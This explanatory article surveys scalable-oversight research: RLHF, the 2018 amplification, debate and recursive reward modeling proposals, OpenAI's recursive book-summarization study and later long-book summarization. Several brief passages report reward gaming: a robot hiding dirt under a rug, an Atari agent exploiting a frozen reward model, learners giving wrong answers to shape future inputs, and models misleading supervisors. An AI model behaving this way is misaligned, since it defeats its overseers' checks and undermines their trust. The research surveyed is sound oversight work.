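# Scalable oversight experiments on GPT-3-era language models, 2021–2022

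## The problem of supervising work that people cannot easily check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks that are too long or too hard for people to evaluate directly. It arises because developers train language models partly on human judgments. People write example outputs or choose the better of two model outputs, and training moves the model towards what they wrote or chose. If they judge badly, the model learns the wrong thing. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at New York University and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran the first sizeable experiments on this problem with large language models and paid human judges.

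*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for a somewhat narrower problem, in which people can reach the right verdict but doing so takes too long to repeat often. Its example was a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants, roughly, an office that would pass a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect for hours after every practice run. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on those.

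Later authors widened the term. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, included tasks that require specialized knowledge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked for supervision that stays effective after models reach human level, even where a model knows things its supervisors do not or acts to mislead them. When good verdicts are merely expensive, a developer can collect a few and get as much training as possible from them, which is mostly what Amodei and colleagues proposed. That approach does not work when no available person can give a good verdict.

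Summaries of novels show why some work is hard to supervise. Suppose a labeler (a person paid to write, compare or rate outputs) receives two fluent summaries of a long novel that she has not read. One of them says the heroine marries a man who in fact dies early in the book, and leaves out the subplot that explains the ending. The labeler could find these errors only by reading the book, which takes many hours, as OpenAI noted in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), and a developer needs thousands of such comparisons. So she picks the summary that reads better. Her choice carries some information about style and almost none about accuracy, but the developer trains the model on it as a judgment of overall quality.

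### Training on human judgments

The OpenAI experiments built on a method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues developed for a much easier task in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The recipe begins with demonstrations, which are examples of people doing the task. Here they were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Behavioral cloning trains the model to imitate them by raising the probability it gives to the text people wrote. Imitation has known weaknesses. The training objective doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms, and it pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones. Imitation also requires people who can do the task.

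Comparisons ask less of people. A labeler sees two outputs for the same input and marks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 64,000 such choices and used them to train a reward model, which takes an input $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Only differences between these numbers matter. If $P$ is the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_0$, the reward model represents its log odds as the difference in reward:

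$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If the reward for $y_1$ is 1 higher, the model predicts that people will prefer $y_1$ about 73% of the time, and if the reward is 2 higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then replaces the labelers. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The language model gets most of its practice in this step. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the Reddit model went through a million rounds, far more than people could have judged.

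The substitution is risky, because the reward model is only an approximation and a model under training can find its mistakes. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduced a clear case from Atari games. When researchers froze the reward model and trained a new agent against it, the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. The usual protection is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

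$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to output $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become a hundred times more likely than at the start loses 4.6$\beta$ of its reward. The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so the penalty is called the "KL penalty". Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains the same formula, and the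 penalty was still typical of RLHF when *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appeared.

The method works well on tasks that labelers can check. A model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to instructions of all kinds, with a team of about 40 contractors. They preferred the resulting model's outputs 85% of the time when comparing them with those of plain GPT-3.

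The KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit a faulty reward model, but it does not help when the reward model has accurately learned a mistaken preference from the labelers. OpenAI had already met a mild form of this problem in its 2019 work, where labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models reflected those ratings. For the Reddit study, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the labelers' choices, until labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time). They could do this because Reddit posts are short enough for them to read. With a novel, researchers who have not read the book can judge a summary no better than labelers who have not read it.

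### GPT-3-era models

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used GPT-3 or close relatives of it. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) as a family of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. A 100,000-word novel is more than sixty times that length.

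These models were also not chat assistants in the later sense. From June 2020 OpenAI (2020) offered access to them through a "text in, text out" interface, in which a customer sent a prompt and got back a continuation. Customers could steer the result by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. By March 2021 developers had more than 300 applications running on GPT-3, some of which already offered conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI (2022) did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, when it became available as a free research preview. The Anthropic experiment is a partial exception, since Bowman and colleagues used a chat assistant that their company had built for research. These models were also far less capable than those of 2026. When METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5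 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on what the model can do.

### Three proposals from 2018

The main ideas for solving the problem are older than GPT-3. Between May and November 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals. In each, AI systems help a person produce or judge an answer that the person could not produce or judge alone.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person facing a hard question splits it into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines their answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might have the copies estimate costs and work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly, then decide how to weigh the results. The model then learns to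 give the combined answer directly. The person can use copies of the improved model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The method requires a person with several copies to do better than one copy alone, but the process can be inefficient, since even a small gain gives the model something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program splitting up the questions. They acknowledged that this left open whether people can split up real tasks.

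In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models debate each other. Each model answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. Asked where to go on vacation, one debater might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater has a reason to attack the weakest point of the other's case, the judge can follow a single line of argument instead of surveying every consideration. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They supported it with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A fast algorithm that checks proposed answers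 directly can solve the problems in NP, a class whose solutions are quick to verify, while the same algorithm judging a debate between perfect players can solve those in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels. Theorists are still working out how the debaters would behave, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticizes the original paper for never formally analyzing the game.

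In recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, people use reward modeling to train models that help them evaluate other models. They first train a model on a task they can evaluate unaided. That model then helps them evaluate a second model on a harder task, and so on. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, people might first train separate helpers to summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes in one model would lead to larger ones in the next. They also warned that the helpers' tasks must together cover every aspect of the work, because training does not constrain aspects that nobody evaluates.

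The proposals share the assumption that judging the help is easier than judging the original task, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) stated in general form in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For example, confirming a bug in a program after someone has pointed it out is easier than finding it. Leike and colleagues had relied on a related but distinct idea, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Their example was finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take an enormously long time, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it.

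It is not hard to find places where the assumption looks weak. Leike and colleagues themselves named yes-or-no questions: someone who does not know the answer learns nothing from looking at the word "yes". They thought the advantage returns if the judge can also ask for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right for an explanation that points to something the judge can look up. A helper who objects that the heroine of the novel could not have married a dead man can cite the page where he dies. But if the helper reports that the summary leaves out nothing important, the judge is back to reading the book. People also differ from the algorithms of complexity theory in that a confident tone or a well-chosen half-truth can sway them. Irving and colleagues accepted that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting is an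 empirical question, and in 2018 nobody had yet put it, or its counterparts in the other two proposals, to human judges working with large language models. The main studies that began to do so, or that tested a part of the idea, were these:

- September 2021: Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books in pieces.
- June 2022: Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained models to write critiques that help people find flaws in summaries.
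- 2022: Alicia Parrish and colleagues, at New York University, ran two studies in which judges short of time read arguments for opposing answers to questions about long stories.
- November 2022: Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, had non-experts answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, a simplified form of a test known as sandwiching.

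## How GPT-3 was trained to summarize whole books in pieces

In their 2021 study, Wu and colleagues estimated that a labeler needs more than 12 hours on average to read a full book, and over an hour more to write a summary of it. They avoided most of that work through task decomposition, splitting a task into smaller tasks whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. Their version of GPT-3 summarized short passages of a book, then summarized the summaries, and repeated this until only one summary remained. Each of these small tasks took a labeler less than a fiftieth of the time that a whole book would, so in the time spent on about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, the labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

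The training books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A single sentence of a novel usually describes a small event, so a program cannot make a good summary by picking out sentences from the text.

### The tree of tasks

A fixed algorithm, rather than a trained model, splits the book. The model summarizes a text directly if it is short enough. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the text into pieces, the model summarizes each piece, and the joined summaries become a new text to summarize. The algorithm is designed to cut at natural breaks, such as blank lines and chapter endings, but does not always do so. A random number shifts the cuts slightly, so the same model can produce different summaries of the same book.

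The tasks form a tree. Leaf tasks, at the bottom, summarize passages of the book, and the task at the top produces the final summary. A task's height is the number of steps on the longest path down to a leaf task, which has height 0. Its depth is the number of steps up to the final summary task, which has depth 0. Labelers read summaries instead of the original text in every task above the leaves.

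A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense by itself, so each task also includes "previous context", the summaries the model has already written for earlier parts of the book at the same depth, in order. For example, someone summarizing pages 5 and 6 also sees summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues tried supplying the earlier text itself, but that worked less well because GPT-3's 2,048-token context window could not hold enough of it.

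Consider a novel of 100,000 words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so the novel has about 133,000 tokens. Leaf passages are typically around 600 tokens long, which gives 222 leaf tasks. Each task at height 1 covers 10 to 13 leaf summaries. At 11 apiece, the novel needs about 20 such tasks. A task at height 2 or above covers at most 8 summaries, so three tasks at height 2 are enough, and one more task combines their results:

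| Height | Depth | Tasks | What the labeler reads, besides previous context | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 222 | A passage of the novel, about 450 words | 128 tokens (about 96 words) |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | About 11 leaf summaries, up to about 1,050 words | 192 tokens (about 144 words) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries from height 1, up to about 1,000 words | 384 tokens (about 288 words) |
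| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 summaries from height 2, up to about 860 words | 384 tokens (about 288 words) |

That makes 246 tasks. The counts are close to the study's averages of about 200 leaf tasks and 20 tasks at height 1. Each summary should be 5 to 10 times shorter than its input, so a leaf summary has roughly 60 to 120 tokens. The ratio is usually lower at the top, where the model may have only two or three summaries to combine. Wu and colleagues raised the limit for the upper levels from 192 to 384 tokens during the project, but typical summaries stayed much closer to 192. A final summary of about 192 tokens is about 700 times shorter than the novel.

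The window also limits the previous context. A 600-token passage and a 128-token summary leave 1,320 tokens, enough for 10 full-length leaf summaries or 22 very short ones. A leaf task near the end of the novel therefore includes summaries of only the preceding 4,500 to 10,000 words, and nothing about the opening chapters.

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short web article about the method, gives figures for a real, smaller tree. The model turned the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* into 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one of 116 words. A reader can trace a doubtful statement in the final summary down the tree to the lines it came from. The method also has no upper limit on book length, since a book eight times as long needs only about one more level.

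### The training loop

Wu and colleagues trained models of two sizes from the GPT-3 family, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. After a first round of behavioral cloning, they repeated a loop of four steps:

1. The best models so far run the whole procedure on a book and fill in its tree of summaries. People could do this too, but it would cost far too much.
2. A program picks one task from the tree.
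3. A labeler reads the input to that task. She either writes a summary of her own, as a demonstration, or chooses the better of two summaries by the model in training.
4. The researchers retrain the model, using the old data as well as the new. Demonstrations go into behavioral cloning, while comparisons train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

On a leaf task, labelers took about two and a half minutes to read the text, another four to write a summary, and one and a half to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same text in pairs, which spread the reading time over three comparisons.

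Wu and colleagues used one model for the tasks at every height. They had first trained separate models for heights 0 and 1, but a single model worked better, and the tasks are similar enough to share one input format. They began each round of reinforcement learning from the latest behavioral-cloning model instead of the best model from reinforcement learning so far. Repeated reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied, and at one point the model strongly favored openings of the form "[X] reflects". The KL penalty was light, with $\beta$ usually set to 0.02, so a 100-token summary lost one point of reward if training had made each of its tokens about 1.65 times as likely as before.

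In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt that ends with a reward. Here each task in the tree was a separate episode: the model wrote one summary, the reward model scored it, and the score affected no other task. OpenAI had done the same with Reddit posts, where summarizing one post was the whole task. Wu and colleagues chose this approach for books because labelers had judged single summaries, so the reward model could score only single summaries. As a result, the reward for a leaf summary did not depend on its usefulness higher in the tree, even if it omitted a detail that the final summary turned out to need. Wu and colleagues left open whether longer episodes, covering more of the tree, would work better. The model would then practice on inputs more like those it meets in use, but the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have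 to score text less like its training data.

### The order of training

Training started at the bottom of the tree and at the beginning of the book, because summarizing bad summaries teaches the model little and doesn't use labelers' time well. Another reason was that Wu and colleagues found labelers agreed with one another less often when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent.

In the first phase, the model was trained only on the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 opening passages that feed the first task at height 1. Labelers usually worked through these passages in one sitting, so they remembered more of the story than the model was given. Wu and colleagues later called this mismatch a mistake. They also said they had made the passages too long, because the reward model performed worse on them than on Reddit posts.

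Once the summaries of the opening passages looked reasonable, the researchers added the height 1 task above them. These tasks together form the "first subtree", which in the example covers about 5,000 words of the novel. A model trained on this subtree could already handle the rest of the tree, including levels not covered in its training.

The last phase used the full tree. To collect data, the program picked a depth at random, then a random task at that depth. If all four depths in the example are equally likely, the single task at the top comes up a quarter of the time, and any particular leaf task about once in 900 draws. Reinforcement learning followed a similar scheme, in which the model wrote a group of neighboring summaries and then combined them. About a third of the model's practice was on leaf tasks, although they make up 90% of the tasks in the example. Wu and colleagues moved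 to the next phase when the model seemed good enough at the earlier tasks, but had no formal rule for deciding this.

### Inputs that change as the model improves

Training one level of the tree changes the inputs to the levels above it. Suppose an older model writes the leaf summaries for a book and tends to produce flat lists of events. The new model learns to combine such lists. When it then summarizes a book by itself, it has to combine its own leaf summaries, which may be more concise and leave more out, and it has not been trained to combine summaries like these.

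Wu and colleagues called this "auto-induced distributional shift", a term from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) for cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. After every round of training, all inputs above height 0 differ somewhat from those in the training data. The effect is worse late in the book and worst near the top of the tree, where the input has passed through the model most often. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they noticed that more training at height 0 generally led to better ratings at height 1, which suggests that the benefit of better inputs usually outweighed the harm of unfamiliar ones.

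Krueger and colleagues considered a more worrying possibility, in which a system that predicts what people will click on improves its score by making its audience easier to predict. In their simplest test, a learner could reduce its future errors by giving a wrong answer now. Ordinary training did not lead to this behavior, but it often appeared when they added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the learners with the best scores. The book model had no comparable incentive within an episode, because the reward for a leaf summary did not depend on how easy that summary made the next task.

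### What the labelers checked

Labelers judged a summary on its coverage of the important points, accuracy and coherence. For higher-level summaries, they also considered whether the summary described larger themes instead of listing events. They were supposed to judge how good a summary was for its length, because a general preference for longer summaries could have taught the model to fill all the available space.

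Labelers compared each summary only with its direct input. For a leaf task, that input is a passage from the book, so a labeler can catch an invented event by checking the passage. At height 1 and above, the input is text that earlier models wrote. If a leaf summary wrongly reports that the heroine accepted a proposal, a height 1 summary that repeats the mistake counts as accurate, and one that corrects it counts as inaccurate. In the example, this applies to all 24 tasks above the leaves, including the one that produces the final summary. Nobody judged whether a final summary was true to the book during training, only in the later tests, for which labelers read whole books.

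OpenAI said its method helped people evaluate book summaries by giving them model-written chapter summaries. This description is generous, because in training the lower-level summaries replaced the book. Wu and colleagues discussed a version closer to the description, in which labelers would judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book and use the lower-level summaries as an aid. They thought this might reduce the build-up of errors, since a labeler who found a contradiction could check the original text. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text, and because it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

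### Comparison with the proposals of 2018

Wu and colleagues presented their method as a special case of iterated amplification, but it leaves out two main parts of that proposal. The first is learning how to split up a task. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a second model learns to choose subquestions by imitating a person. The right subquestions depend on the task. In an example from Leike and colleagues, someone estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year and how long the fruit keeps. The book algorithm splits every book in the same way, whatever the story, and cannot generate a subquestion such as who a new character is. In Christiano and colleagues' toy problems, the second model learned to imitate their hand-written program from between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task. Neither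 study settled whether people can split up hard tasks well.

The other missing part is distillation, in which the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The book model always needs the tree, so summarizing the example novel takes 246 runs. A single model that went straight from book to summary would have needed a far longer window than GPT-3's. Wu and colleagues added that it would have saved little computing, since most of the work is in the leaf tasks. But amplification also relies on distillation to give the next round a stronger helper. Every task in the book study was small enough for a labeler to do unaided in about a quarter of an hour, so the study tested how to supervise work that is too long for people but not work that is too hard for them.

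Wu and colleagues suggested that the study resembles recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are seen as help in evaluating the higher ones. In the version Leike and colleagues described, however, the person uses the help to judge the finished work. Leike and colleagues also warned about aspects of the work that nobody evaluates. That warning applies here to how well the final summary matches the book, which was checked only indirectly, through the chain of smaller judgments beneath it.

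## How good the book summaries were and why they fell short

Nobody compared finished summaries with their books during training, so Wu and colleagues tested the models separately on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summaries were better.

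Three models were trained at each of the two sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. One was trained by behavioral cloning on the full tree, one by reinforcement learning on the full tree, and one by reinforcement learning on only the first subtree. Each model wrote three summaries of every book, with the text split in slightly different places each time.

Labelers gave a 6 to more than 5% of the best model's summaries, and a 5 to more than 15%. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, so the paper reported that the model matched human quality in about 5% of cases. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is about six summaries, and someone who has not read the books cannot tell which six. On average, the model's summaries were far worse than the labelers' own. They also scored well below the model's work on any of the smaller tasks in the tree, because mistakes from every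 level end up in the final summary.

Testing the model still required people to read whole books. Splitting the task had cut the time per training label more than 50-fold compared with whole-book labels, but the 80 readings and human-written summaries used in the test took over 1,000 hours. Labelers could have made about 35,000 comparisons on leaf tasks in that time.

### Training higher in the tree

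Reinforcement learning on the first subtree worked about as well as on the full tree. This can make training cheaper, because labelers can work on short tasks near the start of a book and the model applies what it learns to the rest. The result is less encouraging for the method, because judging summaries of summaries is what distinguishes this study from ordinary RLHF, and labelers' judgments beyond the first subtree seem to have added little.

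The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had seen this in ratings of the smaller tasks and had decided, before the whole-book test, to use the earlier model for their other results. They suggested several causes. They had barely tuned the large models because each run cost so much. Input summaries get worse towards the top of the tree, which makes labelers' comparisons there less reliable. Leaf tasks also made up a much smaller share of the reinforcement learning tasks than they do of a real tree.

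The last of these explanations fits the best full-tree model, which did worse than the best first-subtree model at low levels but better at high ones, but not the final model, whose ratings fell at every level. Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug in the training code or random variation between runs, so the drop is weak evidence that training on high-level tasks is harmful in general.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

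The study's evidence was clearer on how labelers should spend their time. Wu and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models on leaf tasks from the openings of books, using different mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 of each did about as well as imitating 10,000 demonstrations, and with 10,000 of each it did significantly better than imitating 20,000 demonstrations.

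A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including reading, and a comparison took about 1.8 minutes. At those rates, reinforcement learning with about 690 hours of human work matched the results of 1,080 hours of demonstrations, and with about 1,380 hours it beat the results of 2,170 hours of demonstrations.

The larger model also summarized whole books significantly better when trained with reinforcement learning than with imitation. This comparison is harder to interpret because the reinforcement learning models had more training data, while the imitation models benefited from sampling settings that the researchers picked using the test books.

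### Scores on two older benchmarks

BookSum is a collection of well-known books with summaries from study guides. Its main measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. The best book model scored 43.2 on the single-word version, a record in 2021, against 39.5 for the strongest earlier system that wrote its own sentences. A program that could see the reference summary while picking sentences from the book scored 46.6. However, some of the books or their study guides may have been in GPT-3's training data. In *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Goyal and colleagues got GPT-4 to complete several of the reference summaries from their opening words.

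NarrativeQA consists of questions about books and film scripts. A separate model answered them from the summaries alone and scored 21.6 on a version of ROUGE, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system. However, when Wu and colleagues gave the questions to plain GPT-3 with no summary, it beat the previous record on every measure but one. It had evidently learned a good deal about the works during training. The test on new books is much better evidence than either benchmark.

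### Mistakes in the summaries

Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies when her family's camper crashes in the snow, and she watches the survivors as a ghost while her friend Mo investigates the accident. In one model-written summary, which received a 2, Finn does not appear. Mo dies in the crash but attends a wedding some paragraphs later, and Finn's brother is the brother of her sister's boyfriend.

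Labelers also found that many summaries read as lists of events and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model gave too much weight to early material and had trouble with flashbacks. It sometimes used knowledge from outside the text. For example, it put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into its summary of a prequel that they don't appear in. Fiction was harder to summarize than nonfiction. All six nonfiction books in the test ranked among the top eleven by average rating.

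A better model would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but others come from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the leaf task contained only the passage, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who checks this summary against the passage has little reason to object. Labelers at higher levels then treat the proposal as accurate, so the final summary can be wrong even if every labeler judged reasonably.

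A related problem arises in mystery novels, where a detail in an early chapter may become important only at the end. Each task includes summaries of earlier passages but not later ones, so the model's input doesn't show that the detail should be kept.

The hardest case Wu and colleagues described is a theme that builds gradually, such as growing love or resentment between two characters. No single glance or insult is important enough for a chapter summary, and the instructions told labelers to penalize minor details, so they would have been right to prefer a summary that left such moments out. But if every chapter summary omits them, the model has nothing at the top of the tree from which to reconstruct the theme.

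One small experiment suggests that part of this loss is avoidable. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and added the question to every task in the tree, so that the model looked for relevant information from the leaves upward. They judged that 29 of the final texts answered the question correctly, compared with 10 when the model wrote ordinary summaries. However, this method requires someone to choose each question in advance and run the whole tree again for it.

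### Can people judge the parts separately?

The 2018 proposals depend on splitting hard tasks into parts that people can judge separately. This is a stronger requirement than being able to do the parts separately, as the marriage proposal shows. Before the book study, researchers had tested both ideas on people, without machine learning, under the name "factored cognition". This means solving a complex problem through small, self-contained tasks, each given to someone who need not know the whole problem.

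*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes one such test. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, each picking up the notes and code that earlier volunteers had left. One person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

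On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people, because nobody could understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. One player recalled being handed ten pages of notes with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had set out a separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans were right to draw no firm conclusion, because the players were new to this way of working, many problems had only a few turns, and there was no controlled comparison with people working alone.

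Ought, the organization behind the relay, then studied judging. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), it asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked weak, the whole claim counted as false.

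Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the procedure accepted 11 of 49 claims, 10 of which were true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. It was right 69% of the time overall, but only because the researchers had chosen the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. Another reasonable rule gave 59%. The choice of rule made this much difference because judges disagreed so much about individual steps.

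The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film reviewed by Roger Ebert is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support this. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review could gather this from scattered remarks, but the opposing expert could not find a short quotation that made it clear. In another review, a paragraph conveyed that a film was good without any one sentence of praise. The difficulty is the same as with the theme spread through a novel, even though these reviews are short enough to fit on a page.

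Ought thought that larger trees and better instructions would help, and that rebuttals should be allowed to include explanations as well as quotations. These changes could plausibly prevent many of the errors. For example, judges often failed to notice missing evidence, and an opponent might solve that by explaining what was missing. It is less clear that more steps would help when the evidence lies in the overall impression of a text.

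Splitting a task can also help a model make better use of long texts, a benefit that has little to do with supervision. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a study of science questions, had language models work through steps that people had designed, and the splits improved results mostly in this way. This benefit should shrink as models get better at reading long texts whole.

### Once models could read whole books

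Researchers kept using the tree for a while after they had dropped the training method. Chang and colleagues used it with GPT-4 by writing a prompt for each step, and called this hierarchical merging. They compared it with a method in which the model reads a book in order and keeps revising one running summary. Across 100 recent books, annotators marked 353 confusing passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the running summaries, although the running summaries contained more detail.

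The annotators had not read the books. Chang and colleagues measured only whether a summary made sense, because the length of the books made its accuracy too difficult to check. A coherent summary can therefore pass even if it gets the plot wrong, such as whom the heroine marries.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, found a cheaper way to check accuracy. They hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure and asked them to assess 3,158 separate claims from summaries of 26 books. All the summaries came from hierarchical merging, but the size of the pieces varied widely:

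| Model | Largest piece (tokens) | Claims rated faithful to the book | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |

The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model, could usually read one in a single pass. GPT-4 Turbo read pieces almost fifty times as long as GPT-4's, but its summaries were no more accurate and drew more complaints about omissions. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of splitting, but it suggests that longer pieces alone were not enough. The two models with long pieces made fewer mistakes about the order of events but tended to overemphasize the ends of books, whereas the GPT-3 model had favored the beginnings.

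By 2026, giving a model a whole novel was routine. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared summaries of 150 novels by nine models, each able to take in more than 500,000 tokens. Reading everything at once still has drawbacks. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The summary from the full text was usually more complete, but for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest of the books, the judge strongly favored the version from memory in some pairings of writer and judge. The judges were the same two models, and they compared completeness, not accuracy, so the result shows only that a model can leave out a lot of a very long book it has just read.

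Researchers have also revived an idea that Wu and colleagues left for later, which was to let people or models consult the original text when they work with lower-level summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) added relevant source passages at the merging steps and got more faithful summaries from Llama 3.1 models than plain merging produced.

The other approach was to have the model learn or choose how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to search a long text, divide it as it chose and call itself on the pieces. Their method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window, and also did better than ordinary reading on shorter ones. They measured the quality of the results but not whether a person could check the pieces more easily, which was the original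 purpose of splitting.

### Checking long summaries by parts

Someone with a finished summary can split up the checking instead of the writing. The usual way is to break the summary into claims, find the relevant passages for each, and ask a model whether the passages support it. Kim and colleagues tried this on 723 claims from seven of their books, 69 of which were false. They scored each checker on a scale where 1 is perfect, combining the share of false claims it caught with the share of its flagged claims that were in fact false. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 with passages found by a search program, 0.26 with quotations cited by human readers, and 0.39 with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 0.58 with the whole book.

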